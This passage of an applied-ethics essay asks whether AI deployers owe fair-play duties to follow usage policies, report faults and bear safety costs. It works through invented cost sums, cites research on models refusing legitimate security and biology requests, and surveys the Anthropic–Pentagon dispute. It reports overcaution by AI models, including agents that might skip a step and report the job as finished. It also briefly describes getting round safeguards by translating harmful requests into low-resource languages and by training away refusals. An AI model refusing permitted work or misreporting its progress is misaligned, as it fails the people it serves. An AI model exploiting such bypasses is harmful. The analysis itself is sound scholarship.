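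The clinic therefore owes it to other deployers to take its share of the precautions that burden them and benefit it. This duty depends on whether the other deployers actually bear that burden. OpenAI's ban on campaign leaflets does little for the clinic or other deployers, so the clinic's duty to obey it comes only from the contract.

Simmons would probably also require a cooperative scheme, which Finley, drawing on Simmons's later work, defines as one in which people make sacrifices for a shared goal while relying, with good reason, on others to do the same. Most deployers probably don't meet this definition, because they follow a usage policy to avoid being suspended by the provider, without thinking of its other customers. Finley would drop the cooperation requirement. A provider could also encourage cooperation by telling customers which repairs began with a customer's report and how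 many customers send reports. A clinic that knew this and still sent none would be much more like Jones at the well.

### A bakery that uses no AI

A bakery receives fewer fake invoices because the leading models refuse to write them. The bakery has no account with any provider and may never have heard of refusal training. On Simmons's view, it is in the same position as Sam the salesman and owes nothing.

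Klosko's conditions could lead to a different answer if the benefit were important enough. The bakery can tolerate a few more fake invoices but not a biological attack that an AI model helped plan, so protection from such an attack would be presumptively beneficial. Even then, a usage policy contains nothing for the bakery to follow, because the bakery isn't using a model.

The bakery also has a better defence in Finley's argument that people owe nothing to a scheme that only redresses harm done by those who run it. If one city pollutes its own air and its neighbour's, the neighbour's residents don't have to help pay for the clean-up, even though they will breathe more easily. Providers' safeguards mostly reduce dangers that their own models create, so the bakery owes no fair-play duty, however much it benefits.

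The clinic could use the same defence and say that its provider is only fixing the provider's own defects. That is another reason to think the clinic owes the provider nothing beyond the bill. But the other deployers who report those defects didn't cause them, so the clinic still owes those deployers something.

### A law firm with a downloaded model

A law firm downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own servers. The firm sought out the model, so it has accepted a benefit. But there may be no rules under which the model's users share a burden. If the developer released the model under the Apache 2.0 licence, which bans no uses, the firm has received something more like a gift than a place in a cooperative scheme.

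McDermott (2004), in *Fair‐Play Obligations*, accepts that people who benefit from others' efforts sometimes have a moral reason to give something back, but denies that those others gain a right to it. As Tosi reports, McDermott compares the benefits of cooperation to gifts, for which the giver can't demand anything in return. Tosi answers that a cooperative scheme, unlike a gift, has rules about what recipients must give back. On that answer, the principle may still apply to the clinic, but it doesn't apply to the law firm, because nobody attached such rules to the model.

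So the download alone creates no fair-play duty. That duty depends on whether the firm also draws on a scheme with rules. Suppose a group of law firms takes turns testing each new version of the model and shares the results with any firm that joins the rota. A firm that used those results and skipped its turn would owe the others a round of testing.

Fair play gives only weak grounds for objecting if the firm trains away the model's refusals, perhaps because they block questions about a client's murder trial. Other users accept the refusals, but many probably do so because removing them takes work, so they aren't clearly giving anything up for the firm's sake. Anyone who thinks the firm should leave the refusals alone, or at least keep strangers away from the altered model, needs to argue that the altered model might endanger people.

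### A deployer asked for incident reports

Even if a full report costs a deployer $20,000 and saves it only $500, the deployer may still have a duty to help provide it. Under Klosko's benefit condition, the deployer should compare what it gets from everybody's reports with the cost of its own share.

Suppose a provider asks each of its 1,000 deployers for two short notices a year, each costing $200 in staff time. Together, the notices from all deployers lead to three repairs, each of which saves every deployer $500.

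| Repairs a year | Each deployer's benefit | Cost of its two notices | Does it owe the notices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1,500 | $400 | Yes, if most others send theirs |
| 1 | $500 | $400 | Doubtful, because the margin is small |
| 0 | $0 | $400 | No |

A deployer that sends no reports still gets its $1,500 and saves $400, an advantage that the fair-play principle forbids it to take. The lower rows show what happens if the provider ignores most of the reports it receives. With one repair a year, the benefits still exceed the costs, but not by the obvious margin that Klosko wanted in 1987, so a provider that neglects reports weakens the duty to send them.

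A full report raises the question of how to divide its cost fairly. If the $20,000 were split equally among 1,000 deployers, each would pay $20 for a repair worth $500. If shares were proportional to benefits, as Simmons proposed, a hospital chain with 41 of the 1,000 sites would pay $820. The clinic that saw the fault may be the only one able to describe it, which is a good reason for it to write the report but doesn't justify making it bear the whole cost.

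The deployer therefore owes a short notice if others send theirs and the provider acts on them. It owes a full report only if the burden is fair, either because the others share the cost or because every deployer has to write such reports often enough for the work to even out.

A deployer might prefer to pay the provider $400 a year instead of sending notices. Booking errors don't threaten anyone's survival, so Klosko's argument about public radio allows a substitute if the warnings are public. If only members receive them, the members can decide whether to take the money, like the organisers of the potluck. They would often be wise to refuse, because money can't replace an observation that only one clinic has made. A fault that could kill patients or help someone attack a power grid is closer to the case of national defence, and the deployer should report it in the way the scheme requires.

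If ten clinics see the same fault and the engineers need only three full reports, seven clinics could stay silent without harm. But each would have to guess what the others had done, and each would be tempted to assume it was one of the seven. A provider could avoid this by asking all ten to notify it of the fault, then choosing three at random to write full reports.

### Rules made without a vote

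Deployers don't vote on usage policies, and a few weeks' notice of a change doesn't give them a say in it. Clara had the same complaint about the firehouse, and Klosko relies on democratic procedure to prevent some people from deciding what others must contribute.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) tests AI governance against standards from political theory. Legitimacy requires rule-makers to give reasons that the people bound by a rule could reasonably accept. Non-domination requires that people be able to challenge, review and override decisions that affect them. Across six arrangements, including the EU's AI Act and the voluntary commitments of leading AI companies, these two standards were under strain more consistently than the capacity to correct AI systems or the resilience of institutions. Rost made all the ratings alone and presents the patterns as hypotheses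 for others to check.

A deployer's right to leave can partly make up for having no vote on the terms. Klosko doesn't require the potluck to be run democratically, where anyone who dislikes the terms can eat at home. A clinic that objects to Anthropic's terms can build its assistant on another company's model or go back to using the telephone.

The strength of this answer depends on the alternatives. Klosko notes that if John can't avoid the neighbours' walkway without great inconvenience, it may no longer count as a good he is free to refuse. Suppose every leading provider adopted the same burdensome rule and the clinic could no longer run without one of their models. Switching would then be pointless, and the clinic would have a much stronger claim to take part in making the rule or to have someone independent hear its objections. Anthropic lets customers appeal against bans, but it decides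 those appeals itself.

*A Fair Play Account of Legitimate Political Authority* (Tosi, 2017) argues that fair play can give a state legitimate authority, because members of a cooperative scheme must reciprocate one another's cooperation by submitting to its rules. A provider could use this argument to justify rules that protect the scheme's members, such as a ban on sharing logins, but not every term in its terms of service.

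Deployers may also doubt that the provider will do its part. Ramakrishnan (2026) observes that society relies heavily on the leading developers to discover and reduce the risks of their own models, and calls for government bodies or neutral experts to make sure they do. Deployers depend on the same companies and usually can't check their work.

Such doubts can weaken a fair-play duty, since Klosko holds that the duty depends on people actually receiving the benefits. A provider that loosened its safeguards to win customers while holding deployers to strict rules would also distribute the burdens unfairly. But a clinic that wants to save money on reports has a motive to judge its provider harshly. Independent audits would give both sides better evidence.

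### Consent, care and law

Consent is a weak basis for political obligation because too few citizens have ever given it, as critics cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy point out. But nearly all deployers of closed models have consented, since they had to accept the terms to get an account. Their consent also covers rules that help nobody, such as the notice that the clinic's patients don't need.

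Philosophers disagree about whether fair play covers such rules. Michael Huemer imagines a leaking lifeboat whose passengers choose Bob to find a solution. Bob tells everyone to bail out water, pray to Poseidon, whip themselves with belts and pay $50 to Sally, who helped him get elected. Huemer thinks fairness requires only the bailing. Tosi replies that people who disagree about what works sometimes have to commit to the full set of rules, or nobody will bail. Tosi's reply is a reasonable defence of a safety rule whose value experts dispute, but a poor defence of the payment to Sally.

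The duty not to endanger others depends on neither agreement nor benefit. *Black Boxes, Clear Duties* (2025), on the Blog of the APA, argues that a deployer usually controls an AI system's goals, guardrails and monitoring, so it can no longer excuse itself by saying it didn't know what the model was doing. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes a duty of care for certain tasks from responsibility for one's past actions. The clinic owes such care to the woman hiding from her husband, so it should check the identity of anyone who asks for her appointment time, even if its provider is reckless and every other clinic neglects this check.

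A law adds penalties, which apply even to a deployer that rejects any moral duty to obey it. If a legislature passed the law, it also has a democratic origin that a usage policy lacks. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a legal obligation from a moral duty to obey the law, and some philosophers deny that such a moral duty exists.

These grounds often support the same precaution, but they can come apart:

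| | Fair play | Consent | Duty not to endanger others | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clinic never reports minor faults | Wrong if others report and the provider acts | Allowed by the two usage policies | Usually allowed | Usually allowed |
| A clinic using Claude leaves out a notice that its patients don't need | Disputed | Wrong | Allowed | Allowed if it is obvious that they are talking to a machine |
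| A research company shares its login for a model with looser safeguards | Wrong if others protect theirs | Wrong if the contract forbids it | Wrong | Mostly allowed if the use isn't high-risk |
| A law firm removes an Apache-licensed model's refusals and lets strangers use it | Probably allowed | Allowed | Wrong if this makes serious harm likelier | No general ban |

Fair play is the only ground that gives deployers much reason to report minor faults. It is also the easiest for them to dispute, because it depends on what others do, how the provider responds and how the burdens are shared. The clinic has a simpler reason to report serious faults. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Simmons thinks that Klosko's theory actually rests on an unstated moral duty to help supply essential goods, whether or not others contribute. If he is right, a clinic that learns its model has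 told a patient with a heart attack to wait until Thursday should warn the provider the same day, even if no other deployer has ever sent a report.

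## For which uses does the presumption of benefit fail?

Under Klosko's benefit condition, a deployer has no fair-play duty to support a shared measure that burdens it more than it helps. People who call AI safety a public good tend to assume that a shared safety measure leaves everyone who has to bear it better off. This benefit presumption holds for many deployers and fails for some, and a short calculation can help show which.

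### A sum for each deployer

A safety measure saves a deployer some losses, such as fraud, lawsuits and faults that it would otherwise have to put right. The measure also has costs. Staff spend time on compliance, and over-refusal, the blocking of legitimate requests, holds up their work. For one month:

net benefit = expected loss avoided − (requests × over-refusal rate × loss per refusal) − compliance cost

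Here is the sum for three deployers, with invented figures.

| | Loss avoided | Cost of refusals | Compliance cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe app | $200 | 5,000 × 0.001 × $1 = $5 | $50 | +$145 |
| Security-testing firm | $2,000 | 20,000 × 0.08 × $4 = $6,400 | $500 | −$4,900 |
| Hospital triage tool | $10,000 | 50,000 × 0.01 × $5 = $2,500 | $3,000 | +$4,500 |

People rarely ask a recipe app for anything that resembles an attack, but many of the security firm's requests look like a criminal's because clients pay it to break into their networks. The firm would break even only if its over-refusal rate fell from 8% to just under 1.9%. The hospital comes out ahead, but its gain would disappear if its over-refusal rate rose from 1% to 2.8%, or if the average refusal cost $14 instead of $5.

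As with fault notices, the loss a deployer avoids has to include what other deployers' compliance prevents, as well as its own. Otherwise every free rider could claim that it loses more than it gains.

The largest omission is the benefit to third parties. Suppose the safeguards that cost the security firm $4,900 a month also save strangers $10,000 by stopping people who would misuse the same model. The firm loses money, but the overall gain is $5,100. The firm may still have to comply because of a contract, a law, or a duty not to endanger strangers. But nobody can justify its compliance as a fair return for its own gains, and it has a good argument that someone else should share the cost.

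Third parties can also lose. If refusals slow the firm down, its clients' networks and the records of those clients' customers stay open to attack for longer.

Averages can also hide rare but serious harms. The hospital's tool wrongly refuses 500 requests a month. Most of those refusals might be minor annoyances, while one delays treatment for a heart attack. If the patient bears that harm and never sues, it won't appear in the hospital's accounts.

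### Defenders who were refused

The best evidence of over-refusal comes from computer security, where defenders can't do their jobs without discussing attacks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed how Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 answered 2,390 legitimate requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. The researchers used software to search the answers for typical signs of refusal, and also counted vague advice that avoided practical details.

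The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system (closing off ways into it), 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, and none about reading logs. At the overall rate, the invented security firm would lose $8,260 a month, and even at Llama's rate it would lose $3,780.

Saying that the work was authorised made refusals more likely. The models refused 21.8% of requests containing phrases such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), compared with 11.6% of the rest. When Campbell and colleagues reworded the refused requests to remove such phrases, the refusal rate for the same set of tasks fell to 13.7%, so the gap was probably not due only to students mentioning their role mainly when asking for something risky. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned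 to associate these claims with attacks because attackers make them too.

Requests containing words such as "exploit" and "payload" were also refused more often, 30.5% of the time against 11.2% for requests without them. However, those rates imply that only about one request in twenty contained such a word, so something else must have triggered most refusals. The paper's most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for requests with both a suspicious word and a claim of authority, is based on only about ten requests by the same arithmetic.

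All three models date from 2024, so these percentages may not apply to current models. The underlying problem will probably last longer, because a model that sees only text can't check who wrote it. Campbell and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for agents, though they didn't test any. A person can rephrase a refused question, but an agent might skip the step and report the job as finished, leaving the system exposed. They also point out that attackers can use models without safeguards, so the burden falls mostly on defenders.

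### Biology and medicine

In SecureBio's month of tests, one Anthropic model left about 63% of harmless biology prompts unanswered at first and about 43% later. A laboratory that sent it 1,000 such prompts a month and lost $4 on each refusal would have lost roughly $2,520 a month at the earlier rate and $1,720 at the later one. A laboratory's everyday questions may trigger the safeguards less often than prompts written for a biosecurity test, but the change shows how quickly a provider can alter a customer's losses without the customer doing anything.

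Safety measures can also obstruct the work of public health agencies. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how, in 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to enable uses suited to the agency's mission, and the court found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the solution. A county health office with the same problem might wait much longer for a provider's attention.

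The CDC incident gives no refusal rate for a hospital to use in its own calculation. In clinical work, the harm from each refusal may matter more than the rate. A parent whose toddler has just swallowed some tablets may ask how many are dangerous, in the same words as someone planning to poison a child. A refusal delays the parent by minutes that might matter, unless the hospital's tool passes the question straight to a nurse.

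### Weaker protection in some languages

A deployer can also lose because the safeguards do too little for its users. In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated 520 harmful requests into languages with little training data, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 complied with about 1% of the English versions, but with 79% when an attacker could try several of these languages. GPT-4 is long out of date, but in 2025 AI safety institutes from several countries tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu, and again found that the strength of safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm.

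Similar gaps exist between groups who share a language. In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) cite skin-cancer models that are more accurate for lighter skin and speech recognition that does worse with speakers of African American Vernacular English. They want deployers to run their own tests for such differences, since deployers are closer to the people affected.

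Suppose the triage tool's safeguards prevent only 40% as much loss when patients write in Swahili. For a hospital whose patients all write in Swahili, the loss avoided falls from $10,000 to $4,000, and a net gain of $4,500 becomes a net loss of $1,500. Excusing this hospital from the safeguards would leave its patients with even less protection. The hospital needs a provider that tests and trains its safeguards in Swahili.

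### Clients who expect secrecy

Providers find misuse partly by monitoring requests, which is a problem for professions that promise confidentiality. In 2024 the American Bar Association advised lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into an AI tool that learns from its inputs, and said a standard clause in the client's contract isn't enough. In American healthcare, a company that handles patient records for a clinic generally has to sign a privacy agreement first.

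Stored conversations can also end up as evidence. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted, because newspapers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted to examine them. OpenAI said the order didn't affect business customers whose contracts ruled out storing their data. Such a contract protects a law firm's clients, but it makes it harder for the provider to notice misuse that develops over several weeks.

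Suppose monitoring saves a criminal defence firm $1,000 a month but drives away one client a year, worth $60,000. The firm loses an average of $5,000 a month to save $1,000. A recipe app with the same monitoring would lose nothing, since few people mind others knowing what they cook.

### What oversight costs a small clinic

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that human oversight of a high-risk system would cost the organisation using it €5,000 to €8,000 a year in staff time. The Dublin clinic would therefore spend 0.25% to 0.4% of its €2 million turnover on overseeing software that ranks applicants for nursing jobs. If it hires four nurses a year, oversight costs €1,250 to €2,000 per nurse. Having the manager read all the applications would probably cost less.

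The estimate is an average, and the Commission made it before legislators settled the final text. A large hospital would also have more rankings to check, so its costs would be higher. But some of the work, such as learning the system's instructions and deciding who may overrule it, takes about as long for four nurses as for four hundred.

Costs rise sharply if a clinic changes a system's purpose and becomes its legal provider. A study for the Commission estimated that the quality management system the Act requires from providers of high-risk systems costs €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. The Act lets the smallest firms use a simplified version, but few clinics would want to set up even that just because somebody added an instruction to a booking assistant.

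These figures don't prove that the rules are mistaken. The duty to oversee hiring software exists for the nurses who apply, and the figures leave out any effect on them. If the clinic gives up the software and reads the applications itself, the nurses may be no worse off.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-known dispute over a provider's restrictions involves the US Department of Defense, a far more powerful customer than a clinic. Defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security work. By January 2026 the usage policy for the department allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons could kill without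 human direction.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop them as well. If it refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in early March.

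The two restrictions may differ in whether they benefit the department. Anthropic argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. If that is correct, banning this use also protects American soldiers, and the department may gain from the ban. Anthropic objected to mass surveillance on the grounds that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. That ban mainly benefits the people the department might watch, so the department could lose more than it gains, even if the ban is justified.

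For the government, the central issue was who decides how the military uses AI. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed a brief supporting the government, argues that a company may refuse the military's business but can't expect to become part of its systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". It wants people accountable to the public to set the terms of war. The government also said it couldn't trust Anthropic to preserve the integrity of its models.

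Anthropic's Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions, said that the company had never objected to any particular operation, and offered to help the department move to another supplier. The restrictions were only contract terms. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic couldn't enforce them technically and couldn't directly see how the department used Claude. The government conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

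Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She struck down one designation and blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but noted that the department could still choose its suppliers. The administration was divided. A week after the ruling, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

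The appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, two to one, on the designation under the second law. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and took seriously the danger that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). It also held that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it doing authorised work (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). At the hearing in May, the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

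Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work.

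Neither court had to decide whether the two restrictions make anyone safer. The majority's fear of a shutdown is relevant to whether the department can rely on Anthropic, but it has little bearing on whether a contractual ban makes people safer, because a ban can't switch anything off. The argument from accountability is stronger. Voters can remove a government, so it has a better claim to the final say than an insurer that wants to refuse claims automatically. But voters can't easily judge surveillance they don't know about, and foreigners whom a faulty weapon might kill have no vote.

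Anthropic's refusal may also protect few people. If another supplier offers the same capability without the restrictions, the department can still do what it intended, just as a criminal can switch to the model with the weakest safeguards.

### When the rules come from richer countries

Most countries use AI built by foreign companies and have little influence over its safeguards. Blomquist and colleagues warn that safety requirements could hold back the use of AI against poverty and entrench old inequalities between countries. A powerful state might set standards that mainly serve its own interests, even if they give other countries some protection. Following good safety practice also takes specialists, who are a rival good. If a hospital in Nairobi hires an engineer to run its safety tests, a rural clinic can't employ the same person.

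Suppose a rural clinic without a doctor uses the triage tool for 1,000 requests a month. If the safeguards save it as much per request as they save the large hospital, it avoids losses of $200. The over-refusal rate is again 1%, but each refusal costs $20 instead of $5, because the clinic can't send the patient to a doctor on site. Refusals then cost $200 too, so the clinic loses money overall if compliance costs anything.

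The best-known response to this problem is the climate policy principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", recognised in the 1992 Rio Declaration and the UN climate convention adopted that year. All countries share the task, but those that did more to cause the problem, or can better afford to solve it, do more of the work. Under the same principle, the AI provider might pay for safety tests in Swahili, while the rural clinic sends a short notice when something goes wrong.

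The reply works well for costs but less well for levels of protection. Misuse resistance is a weakest-link good, so if providers could sell models with weak refusals in poorer countries, people anywhere who intend harm would try to get access there. The treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals addressed a similar problem by giving developing countries ten extra years and a fund, paid for by richer countries, to help them switch, but the phase-out eventually applied to everyone. A fund for AI safety could pay for local-language tests and clinic staff's time, but it would not reduce the $20 refusals, which only better safeguards can do.

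Differences in safe deployment pose less risk to other countries. A rural clinic might reasonably let its tool give first-aid advice that a city hospital would leave to a nurse, since the rural patients may have no nurse to ask.

### Remedies and the people they miss

Under verified access, a provider loosens its safeguards for customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. OpenAI has offered this for security work since February 2026. Customers establish their authority through their accounts instead of in the conversation, where Campbell and colleagues found that claims of authority backfired. Suppose the check costs the security-testing firm $100 a month and cuts its over-refusal rate from 8% to 1%. Refusals then cost 20,000 × 0.01 × $4 = $800, and the firm gains $600 a month instead of losing $4,900.

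A registered company with a website and paying clients can easily pass such a check. The students at the competition might fail it, and so might a volunteer who maintains widely used free software. A defence lawyer may be unable to explain a request without breaching client confidentiality. Verified access also does little to help a patient or parent who asks a sensitive question through someone else's product.

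Another remedy is to let deployers adjust the safeguards themselves. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose rating a security request on five points:

- how much it would contribute to an attack
- how dangerous that attack would be
- how technically complex the request is
- how much an answer would help defenders
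- how often legitimate users ask for such things

An organisation could then choose how much risk to accept in return for defensive benefit. A company that investigates computer break-ins might allow detailed analysis of malicious software, while a school might not. The ratings depend on what a request contains, not on what the user says about it, so a student would no longer be penalised for mentioning the blue team.

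But a criminal who sends an identical request through the same service gets the same answer. The provider therefore has to keep an outer limit that no deployer can change, so adjustable safety settings don't help defenders whose work falls outside it. They also wouldn't help a clinic where nobody knows how to set them. Strangers who might be harmed by a careless setting have no say in it.

A deployer might instead offer a measure that gives the same protection in another way. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't interfere with the model. A law firm could have a similar monitor and appoint one of its own partners to read the alerts. Clients' secrets would stay inside the firm, but the provider would no longer see patterns across several firms unless the partner reported the alerts without identifying anyone.

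The parties also have to agree on what counts as an equivalent measure. In the Pentagon dispute, the department in effect offered the law as a substitute for Anthropic's two restrictions. Anthropic replied that the law had fallen behind what AI can do. An independent assessor might settle such a disagreement between a provider and a law firm, but the Pentagon seems very unlikely to accept one. Equivalent measures also favour large organisations. A lawyer who works alone can't supervise the monitor independently, because every alert would concern that lawyer's own requests.

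Lawmakers can also scale duties to a deployer's size and to the risk of its use. Raman and colleagues recommend guidelines on which models and systems each rule should cover, so that companies with few resources don't carry too much of the burden. The Dublin clinic could then do a brief check of its hiring software, while a hospital group would have to do a full review.

A deployer's size is a poor guide to its danger, however. A team of three can run a chatbot that a million people use, and a small clinic's patient can be hurt as badly as a large hospital's. If the law excuses the clinic from some of the safety work because it is small, that patient gets less protection, unless the provider or the state does the work instead.
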